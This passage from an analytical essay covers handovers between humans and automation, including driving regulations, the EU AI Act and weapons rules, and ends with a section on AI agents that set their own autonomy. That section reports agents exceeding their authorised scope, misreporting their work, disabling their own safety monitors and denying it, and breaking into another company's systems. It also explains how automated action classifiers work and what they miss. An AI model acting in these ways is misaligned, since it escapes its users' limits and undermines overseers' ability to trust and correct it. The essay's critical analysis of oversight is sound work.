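The tracing condition should help, because it requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. It would protect a driver from blame if nobody had explained the car's limits. But it requires only one such person, so an investigator who finds a trained operator with a clear job description could look no further, even if engineers and managers understood the risks better and had more power to reduce them.

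A company could create a crumple zone even by improving its paperwork. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's phone policy was part of a longer booklet, and operators didn't sign it separately. Afterwards, Uber had each operator sign it. The NTSB treated this as an improvement, and signing probably makes operators take the rule more seriously, but it also makes them easier to blame if there is another crash.

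The change is reasonable because Uber gave operators more help at the same time. It put a second person back in the car, limited each shift in the driver's seat to four hours, and installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. These measures give operators a fair chance of fulfilling the duty they sign for; without them, the signature would mainly have protected Uber.

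### Grace periods and better records

One possible remedy is a grace period after a handover, during which the person taking over wouldn't be responsible for failing to avoid a danger that was already developing. A five-second period would cover the driver who hit the lorry in the invented example. A legislature could also protect such drivers by giving users immunity.

No fixed grace period would suit everyone, since some people need far longer than others to take over. It also shouldn't excuse a driver who does something reckless two seconds after taking the wheel, or who neglected a duty before the handover. For that reason, it wouldn't have helped Vasquez. It wouldn't have helped the pilots of Flight 447 either, because they were still confused after four minutes. If the driver isn't responsible during the grace period, someone else has to be, or the period creates a responsibility gap.

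Better records would help in more cases, as long as they cover what each person could have done and not just who had control. For Tempe, such a record might look like this:

| Who | What they could have done | When |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road and braked | Until about two seconds before impact |
| Uber's engineers | Let the software brake hard to reduce an impact, and found a way to keep Volvo's braking active | Before the trip |
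| Uber's managers | Kept a second operator in the car and checked the recordings | In the months before |
| Arizona's transport department | Supervised the tests more closely | Before and during testing |

Records don't always favour the operator. At Tempe they exposed the one-second pause, but they also contradicted Vasquez's account of the tablet. Records can also be one-sided. A camera filmed Vasquez throughout the trip, but none captured the managers' decision to remove the second operator. To keep a fair record, a company would have to document such decisions too, and make the documents available to any driver or operator facing blame.

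Elish suggests certifying how the human and the machine work together, a change that could come earlier. A regulator could ask a company to show that ordinary operators, after an uneventful hour, notice a failure and take over in time. If most of them can't, the company shouldn't be allowed to count the operator as a safeguard.

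## What the law requires of handovers and human intervention

Before a system goes on sale, regulators can examine what a handover will require of people. For cars that drive themselves on motorways, the main text is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. It applies only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h.

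*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets separate rules for cars that only assist the driver. Under these rules the driver is responsible for control throughout, so there is no handover in the legal sense.

### The ten seconds after a transition demand

A transition demand is the car's request for the driver to take over. Under Regulation 157, the car must issue one as soon as it detects a fault or an unexpected event that it can't handle, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before getting there if the driver doesn't respond.

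The car has to keep driving while it waits. At 130 km/h, with no response from the driver, the shortest normal sequence is:

| Time after the demand | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends any entertainment on its own screens | 0 metres |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and includes one that the driver can feel | 144 metres |
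| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights | 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a stop, braking at 4 metres per second every second | 524 metres |

In this manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than four metres per second squared. A car at this speed must therefore issue its demand at least 524 metres before the exit, unless it slows down earlier.

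Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in experiments. But the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study took 25.7 seconds, and the car would have stopped by then.

Sudden hazards leave much less time. At 130 km/h, the regulation requires the car's sensors to detect objects reliably at 150 metres, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. The car must therefore be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle. At speeds up to 60 km/h, it must also avoid a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view, but above that speed it only has to try to reduce the danger. The regulation allows for unavoidable collisions, but the system may not switch itself off because one is coming. This rule protects the driver from a last-second handover that could create a moral crumple zone.

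In the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder or the lane it is already in. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to reach a safer place. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the engine is restarted.

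### Checking that the driver is available

The car must monitor the driver the whole time it is driving. It must issue a transition demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

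Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car records both signs. The car could take 30 seconds to detect this, warn for 15, and then wait another 10 before it starts to stop. In those 55 seconds it would travel almost two kilometres at 130 km/h. This delay is acceptable only because the car must be able to drive safely without help throughout.

Availability is a low standard, since a driver absorbed in a film also blinks and moves their head. Regulation 157 therefore has a second test, attentiveness, which the driver passes by looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or keeping their head turned mainly towards the driving task. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand to take over, the system may switch off only once it has confirmed that they are attentive. The driver can also override the system by steering firmly enough, and the force required depends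 partly on whether they are attentive.

These checks would prevent a sleeping driver from taking over by grabbing the wheel. They might not have helped the driver in the invented lorry crash, who could have passed the checks by looking straight at the lorry. The regulation gives such a driver some protection, because the handover must not switch off any automatic emergency braking the car has, a backup that Uber's test car lacked.

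Other provisions deal with mode confusion. When the system switches off, it must not drop into a lesser mode that still controls the car's speed or steering. This rules out the silent change to "speed only" that left nobody steering in the earlier example. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows but keeps steering, and issues a transition demand.

The introduction to the regulation states that the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed rules allow exceptions. The system may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre, and it may weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision. These exceptions give the system the kind of authority that Inagaki defended.

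Every car with such a system must record when the system switched on and off, why it issued each transition demand, when it suppressed the driver's input, and when it began an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. The recorded times can be wrong by up to a second. In the Tempe crash, only 1.2 seconds passed between the start of the braking pause and the impact, so an investigator of a similar crash would need more precise data from another recorder. The record also doesn't have to show where the driver was looking at the handover.

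### The new UN regulation

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for automated driving in general, including cars with nobody ready to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) dates the vote to 24 June.

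After the vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation 185 to the countries concerned on 30 July. It will count as adopted and enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries that prefer to write the requirements into their own law. On 15 October, experts held a first workshop on implementing both texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

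*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of automated driving under the new rules. One needs a "fallback user" who takes over on request, and the car must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. The other kind has no fallback user, so it can't rely on a handover.

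According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented case that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This could help with handovers, because a fixed test can't cover every driver and road, while monitoring could reveal that many owners respond late. However, the approach gives drivers fewer definite numbers to rely on than Regulation 157 does, and much depends on how closely authorities examine the manufacturer's evidence.

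GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to keep applying Regulation 157 to lane keeping systems unless they already have approval under the new regulation.

### Drivers' duties in Britain and Germany

Regulation 157 governs the car and leaves the driver's legal duties to each country. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the user-in-charge, a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is on. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle behaves in that mode. PACTS (2024), a British road-safety body, explains that the user remains responsible for other matters, such as roadworthiness and taking over when notified.

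Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including the use of its lights and signals. The immunity does not cover the user's own condition, such as being drunk.

The immunity can continue after a handover. Suppose the car swerves towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. The user is now the driver, but is still immune if the offence results from what the car did earlier and not also from careless driving after the handover. The test for careless driving is what a careful and competent driver would have done "in the circumstances", which should allow a court to consider how little time the user had. This avoids the main drawbacks of a fixed grace period.

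A user who ignores a transition demand loses immunity for the car's driving once the time for responding runs out. The Act does not fix that time in seconds but provides for conditions on each authorised vehicle, which must allow the user enough time to take over and ensure that the vehicle deals safely with a user who doesn't. The user may therefore be prosecuted for how the car drives after the deadline, even though the car should still be able to reach safety.

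British drivers did not gain this protection when Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, because the section defining the user-in-charge did not come into force then. After the UN vote in 2026, Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* described the secondary legislation needed to implement the Act as still to come.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has treated the person who switches on the automation as the driver, even while the car is driving itself. That person may turn away from the road but must remain alert enough to take over without delay. They must do so when the car signals them to, or when they notice, or obviously should notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

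If thick smoke drifts across the motorway and the car doesn't demand a takeover, a German driver who can see that the system isn't designed for such conditions still has to take over. In the same situation, a British user-in-charge would have immunity for the way the car drove, because the car had issued no demand. The German rule adds a human safeguard in case the system fails to recognise conditions it isn't designed for, but it puts more of the risk on a person whom the law has allowed to look away.

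Compensation follows different rules from punishment. In Germany the vehicle's keeper is generally liable to victims even if the keeper was not at fault. In Britain a 2018 law makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then seek to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Victims can therefore receive compensation before anyone has settled whether the handover was fair.

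In 2021, Germany added rules for driverless cars. They require a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving function remotely and approve manoeuvres that the car proposes. A car that can't continue must be able to stop by itself in the safest possible place. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles do not require the vehicles to monitor a driver's availability.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

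The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Article 14 requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally;
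- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, according to *The National Law Review* (2026). Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law, and the Act excludes military systems altogether.

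Article 14 is broader than Regulation 157 but much less exact. A clerk in the EU who reviewed an automated credit limit would need the means to understand and override it. The organisation using the system would also have to choose someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for reviewing each case or a minimum number of wrong decisions the clerk must be able to catch. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator may still find it hard to prove that oversight was ineffective when every required tool was present.

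The provision on automation bias has the same difficulty. Training could make people such as those in the firefighting experiment fully aware of automation bias without changing how often they intervene.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stop button is useful only if the system can stop safely. Cutting the power stopped MCAS on Flight 302 but left the crew unable to move the stabiliser. Halting an AI agent after it has withdrawn money from one account but before it has deposited the money in another may also do more harm than letting it finish the transfer.

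Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring a halt "in a safe state". For the payment agent, that could mean completing the transfer or reversing it before stopping. The requirement lets the user stop the agent, but it also means the engineers have to decide in advance what the agent does with unfinished work. Some systems cannot halt safely in the middle of a task. An aircraft at cruising height has to keep flying, so its crew need a way to control it after they switch the automation off.

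Regulation 157 is a better model for such cases because it specifies what the machine does when the human is absent. In its minimal risk manoeuvre, the car keeps driving for a period and then stops. A car that stops in a motorway lane at night may still be in serious danger from the traffic behind it. The rules allow this when the car can't reach a better place, and the danger is one reason to require lane-changing ability at higher speeds. A power to stop is therefore enough for a system that can be left idle, but where stopping can itself cause harm, the law should also require a safe way to continue until someone can take over or the machine can reach a safe state.

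### Human judgment over weapons

The January 2023 version of the US defence department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human to approve each attack. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.

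If a weapon can't keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, the directive also requires it to end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. This rule would not have saved the school in the earlier example of the commander who lost contact, because the weapon stayed within every limit. The directive doesn't set a minimum time for a human to intervene or define how much judgment is appropriate.

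No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Since 2023 a group of government experts in Geneva has had a mandate to draft elements of an international instrument by the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The chair's draft of May 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" but left open what control a particular context requires. The group works by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly, which has held its own consultations in New York, can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they don't bind states.

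### Ability, risk and fallback

The rules differ most in what they expect of the human and what happens if the human fails.

| Rules | Human's ability to intervene | Risk of a failed handover | Machine's duty to cope alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Car checks availability and attentiveness | Left to national law | Must keep driving, then stop |
| British Act | User must have enough time to take over | User can be prosecuted after the deadline | Must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond |
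| German rules for cars with drivers | Driver must stay alert enough to take over | Driver is answerable for not taking over; keeper is liable to victims | Follows the international vehicle rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider supplies the means; user organisation assigns competent people | Not assigned by Article 14 | Must be able to halt in a safe state |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Operators need training and a clear interface | Not assigned to one person | Must end the attack or seek input if it can't keep to the limits |

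Regulation 157 comes closest to testing real ability, because it requires the car to check the actual driver during the journey. But its approval tests examine whether the car can recognise an available driver, not whether ordinary drivers can take over well after an hour with nothing to do. A car can therefore pass even if many of its drivers would brake late or swerve. Adding a test of human performance, as Elish's argument implies, would be expensive, and the results would vary with the people tested. Such a test would matter less for a car that can always reach safety alone than for a credit system or a weapon, where the human may be the only safeguard.

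## AI systems that set their own level of autonomy

UN Regulation 157 lists the kinds of event that require a car to hand control back to its driver. Developers cannot write a complete list for a software agent that does tasks as different as repairing programs and booking flights, so they let the agent make some of the decisions about when to hand back control. The agent partly sets its own level of autonomy by deciding, as it works, whether to ask its user, continue or stop, within limits that the user and the developer have set.

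### How an agent comes to ask

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users could exempt particular commands or turn off all the questions. Only the user could change these permissions, so the arrangement was human-initiative.

Many users tired of approving actions, so Anthropic built software to make most of these decisions, as described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that only read or search go ahead without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later. Other actions, such as commands that reach outside the project, go to a second AI model, the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about anything it has flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the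 reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user.

OpenAI has a similar system for its programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage, and needed no approval. A reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the working agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask its user in three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

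Anthropic also trains its models to seek clarification when a task is ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, under the new version, models should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and users can override the rule on controlling side effects. A trained habit is less dependable than a permission setting because it is only a tendency and may not hold in unfamiliar situations.

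### What users approve and when they interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. On Feng and colleagues' scale, these users were moving from approver towards observer.

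Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The figures show how often people stepped in, but give little evidence of whether they did so when it mattered.

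The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. People mainly interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32%), or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). An AI model sorted these reasons into categories, and the data come from one product that people use mostly for programming.

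In a separate sample, from other companies' software that runs on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved.

Human approval can also be a weak safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most individual requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test how closely people check requests, the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them.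 Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. But that wouldn't easily explain why they did worse as the session went on. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. That comparison is weaker, because users chose their own settings and may have been doing different kinds of work. The company also has an interest in the result, since it made automatic review the default for most of its subscribers in August 2026.

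### The case for letting the agent choose

If people stop reading requests after the first few dozen, an agent that asks three times is more likely to get a considered answer than one that asks 720 times. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a version of this idea with 450 participants, who provided personal information, including some they wanted to keep private. An agent then spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. One version asked for approval before every message, another never asked, and a third asked only when a detector found something sensitive in the message. The agents also differed in how much of the personal information they could use.

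People whose agent asked selectively felt more in control than people whose agent always asked, although they approved fewer messages. They were also somewhat more likely to notice when the agent had revealed something private (68%, compared with 62% of those whose agent always asked and 58% of those whose agent never did). Every version displayed the same warning about sensitive content, so the warning alone can't explain the difference. But each group had only 50 people, so the gap of six percentage points between selective and constant asking amounts to three people and could easily be chance.

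The detector also missed about 16% of the disclosures, and in the selective version those messages went out without anyone's approval. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that selective asking makes people comfortable than that it gives them control.

Another argument for self-set autonomy is that people sometimes give harmful orders. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) uses the example of a guide dog, which refuses to step into the road when a car is coming, whatever its handler says. A machine would need five steps to do the same. It would start with a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe, and work out what the handler wants at the moment. It would then infer how the handler plans to get it and check that plan against both goals. If it found a conflict, it would suggest an alternative, ask a question or refuse.

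These steps allow for more than emergency stops. A guide robot might be able to obey "turn left" safely but recognise that the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It could propose another route straight away. As with the car that steered Lucy round the wreck, this improves tracking because the robot responds to the handler's wish to arrive safely as well as to the latest instruction.

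Some of Mirsky's other examples are more troubling. A warehouse robot breaks out of its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire, and a car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is seriously ill. The guide dog only declines to do something, whereas the warehouse robot gives itself a permission that people had withheld. If the dog is wrong, its handler waits at the kerb for a while, but if the robot mistakes steam for smoke, it needlessly takes explosives out among people.

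### The off-switch game

Whether an agent should go ahead or let a person decide depends partly on which of them is more likely to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure that its owner would want it. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner choose between allowing the action and switching it off. Suppose the robot's only goal is to do what its owner wants, and the owner always judges correctly. Waiting is then better than the other two options whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, and only as good as the better of them when the robot is certain.

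Real owners make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The human misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad. The expected values are

acting: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

deferring: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

In the second line, the first term comes from good actions that the human allows and the second from bad actions that the human wrongly allows. Deferring beats acting when 10(p − e) is greater than 20p − 10, which simplifies to

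e < 1 − p

The right-hand side is the probability that the action is bad. The agent should therefore defer if the human is less likely to misjudge the action than the agent is to do harm by going ahead. (If p is below 0.5, switching off is better than acting, so the agent should compare deferring with switching off instead.)

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who is never wrong | Defer to a human who is wrong 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring is worthwhile |
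|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |

The same reviewer helps greatly when the agent is uncertain but hinders slightly when the agent is confident. This seems to favour letting capable agents act alone, although the 5% limit depends on several assumptions.

The 5% limit on the human's error rate at p = 0.95 assumes that good and bad outcomes are equally large. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, the limit would rise to about 34%, so a fairly unreliable human would still be worth asking before an action that could do serious damage. The calculation also assumes that asking has no downside. With the bad outcome at −10, even a perfect human adds only 0.5 at p = 0.95, so it would be better not to ask if the delay lost more than that.

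The calculation also assumes that the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions, but the testers who approved dangerous commands mostly made one kind of error. With p at 0.95, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad actions is still worth consulting if they block fewer than about 0.7% of good ones. But their help is worth at most 0.068 on the same scale, so even a trivial burden of asking would outweigh it.

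Finally, the agent's goals have to match the human's, its estimates of p and e have to be accurate, and it has to leave the off switch working. If it estimates p at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the human is wrong 10% of the time, it will act and get an average result of 2, when deferring would have averaged 5.

### How the agent's judgement fails

An agent can't easily correct that kind of overconfidence itself. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions. For example, an agent may believe that a resource is only for testing when other people depend on it. The agent has no doubts, so it doesn't ask, which is another form of the recognition problem. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, which suggests that it can partly estimate its own uncertainty, but Anthropic accepts that it may be stopping at the wrong moments. To find out, researchers would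 have to compare the points where it asked with the points where it went wrong.

Training can also discourage an agent from asking when it is uncertain. Suppose an agent earns one point for a task that passes its tests, and nothing for a wrong result or for stopping to ask. Guessing then earns more on average than asking, even if only one guess in ten is right. If the developers gave 0.8 points for asking, the agent would do better to ask whenever its chance of success was below 80%. On hard tasks it might then ask almost every time, and users would complain that it rarely finished them.

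OpenAI faced this trade-off with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it designed to handle complex tasks with less human help. In September 2026 the company shelved the model's planned October release. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story on CNA, internal tests found that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised.

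In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as finding the line between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes hard. The model had become less lazy but worse at staying within scope. This would be expected if training for persistence weakens the habit of asking, but one model's results can't establish the cause. OpenAI's decision to scrap the release shows that a developer can detect this problem beforehand and act on it.

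The same tests found that the model sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that it fell short in how it "communicates back to the user" about its work. Selective reporting matters more as autonomy increases, because a user who has stopped approving each step relies on the agent's summary to decide whether to intervene. If that summary is false, a user with full formal authority to intervene may see no reason to. Training might encourage selective reporting if the people or programs grading the agent reward a summary that sounds successful and can't see what it leaves out. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two further cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of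 their own work, and that one of the agents then denied it.

An agent's scope can also widen gradually within a single task, through steps that each seem to serve the request. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

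Over months, users widen an agent's autonomy themselves. Each time someone tires of a question and clicks "don't ask again", the permission outlasts the task that prompted it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a question, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to Anthropic, the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The agent's frequent questions led people to raise its autonomy level, though no agent raised its own. Like the lorry driver Ana's "always join" setting, these permissions can remain in force long after the user has stopped thinking about them.

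In one of the most serious known incidents, in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents assigned to complete a security test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Mint notes that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, so they are a poor guide to how often ordinary products exceed their scope. They do show how far an agent can depart from its task when the limits around it fail.

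### Lowering autonomy without raising it

An agent that wrongly gives itself permission may destroy something nobody can restore, which is worse than wasting some of its user's time with a needless question. A sensible rule therefore lets an agent lower its own autonomy level whenever it likes, but lets only a person raise it. Under this rule, the agent could ask a question, pause or restrict itself to reading files, but it could not extend its own permissions or decide that an old approval covers a new kind of action.

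Claude Code's automatic review applies part of the rule. Its classifier blocks the agent's attempts to change its own permission settings, and repeated blocks return the session to manual approval.

One objection to the rule is that a machine sometimes has to take control in an emergency, as the F-16's collision-avoidance system does when a pilot blacks out. But people gave that system its authority in advance, for one narrow situation, so it doesn't raise its own level of autonomy. The owners of the warehouse could likewise authorise the robot to leave its area if the fire alarm sounds. They would have to think of the emergency first, so any good the agent might do in an unforeseen one would be lost. That loss seems acceptable for now, given how often agents misjudge their scope in ordinary work.

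Lowering autonomy also has drawbacks. An agent that stops halfway through a payment can leave the money withdrawn but not delivered. If an agent asks for approval too often, people learn to approve without reading or turn the requests off, so its caution leads the user to raise its autonomy level.

The rule is also useless if the agent can alter whatever enforces it. Permission limits should therefore be enforced outside the agent, for example by the accounts it uses or the sandbox it runs in. These limits work even when the agent is badly mistaken about its own competence, because they don't depend on its judgement. They matter most for actions that nobody can undo. As Zheng and colleagues point out, a team can reverse a coding agent's changes to a stored program, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical process.

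Outside limits are coarse. They can stop an agent from opening a database, but an agent that needs the database for its work can still delete the wrong records. Independent checks on individual actions help prevent such errors. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. When Anthropic included those explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

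Even without them, it missed 17% of 52 such actions from real sessions, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for instance because they had approved something similar earlier. The sample is small, but it consists of real attempts to be helpful that went too far, so it is probably a better test of scope than the obviously dangerous commands in the later study, of which the classifier missed 11%. A checking model from the same developer may also miss some of the same problems as the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

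Logged reasons offer the least protection on their own. An agent that reports its work selectively can also log its reasons selectively, and a log can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time. The log is more useful alongside a separate record of the agent's actions, which the surrounding software should make and the agent should be unable to edit. A reviewer can then compare the two, and a mismatch is a good reason to lower the agent's autonomy level. Honest reasons also help the user correct a mistake. A user who reads "I assumed that the branches on the server were yours" can find the faulty assumption much faster than one who has only a list of deleted files.

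Automatic review also affects responsibility, because no human has considered the actions it approves. The user's control then comes mostly from choosing the setting, so they need to know what it does. A user who knows that the classifier missed about one in six overeager actions in a test can decide to deny the agent access to an important database, but one who accepted automatic review because it was the default may never have considered whether to do so.
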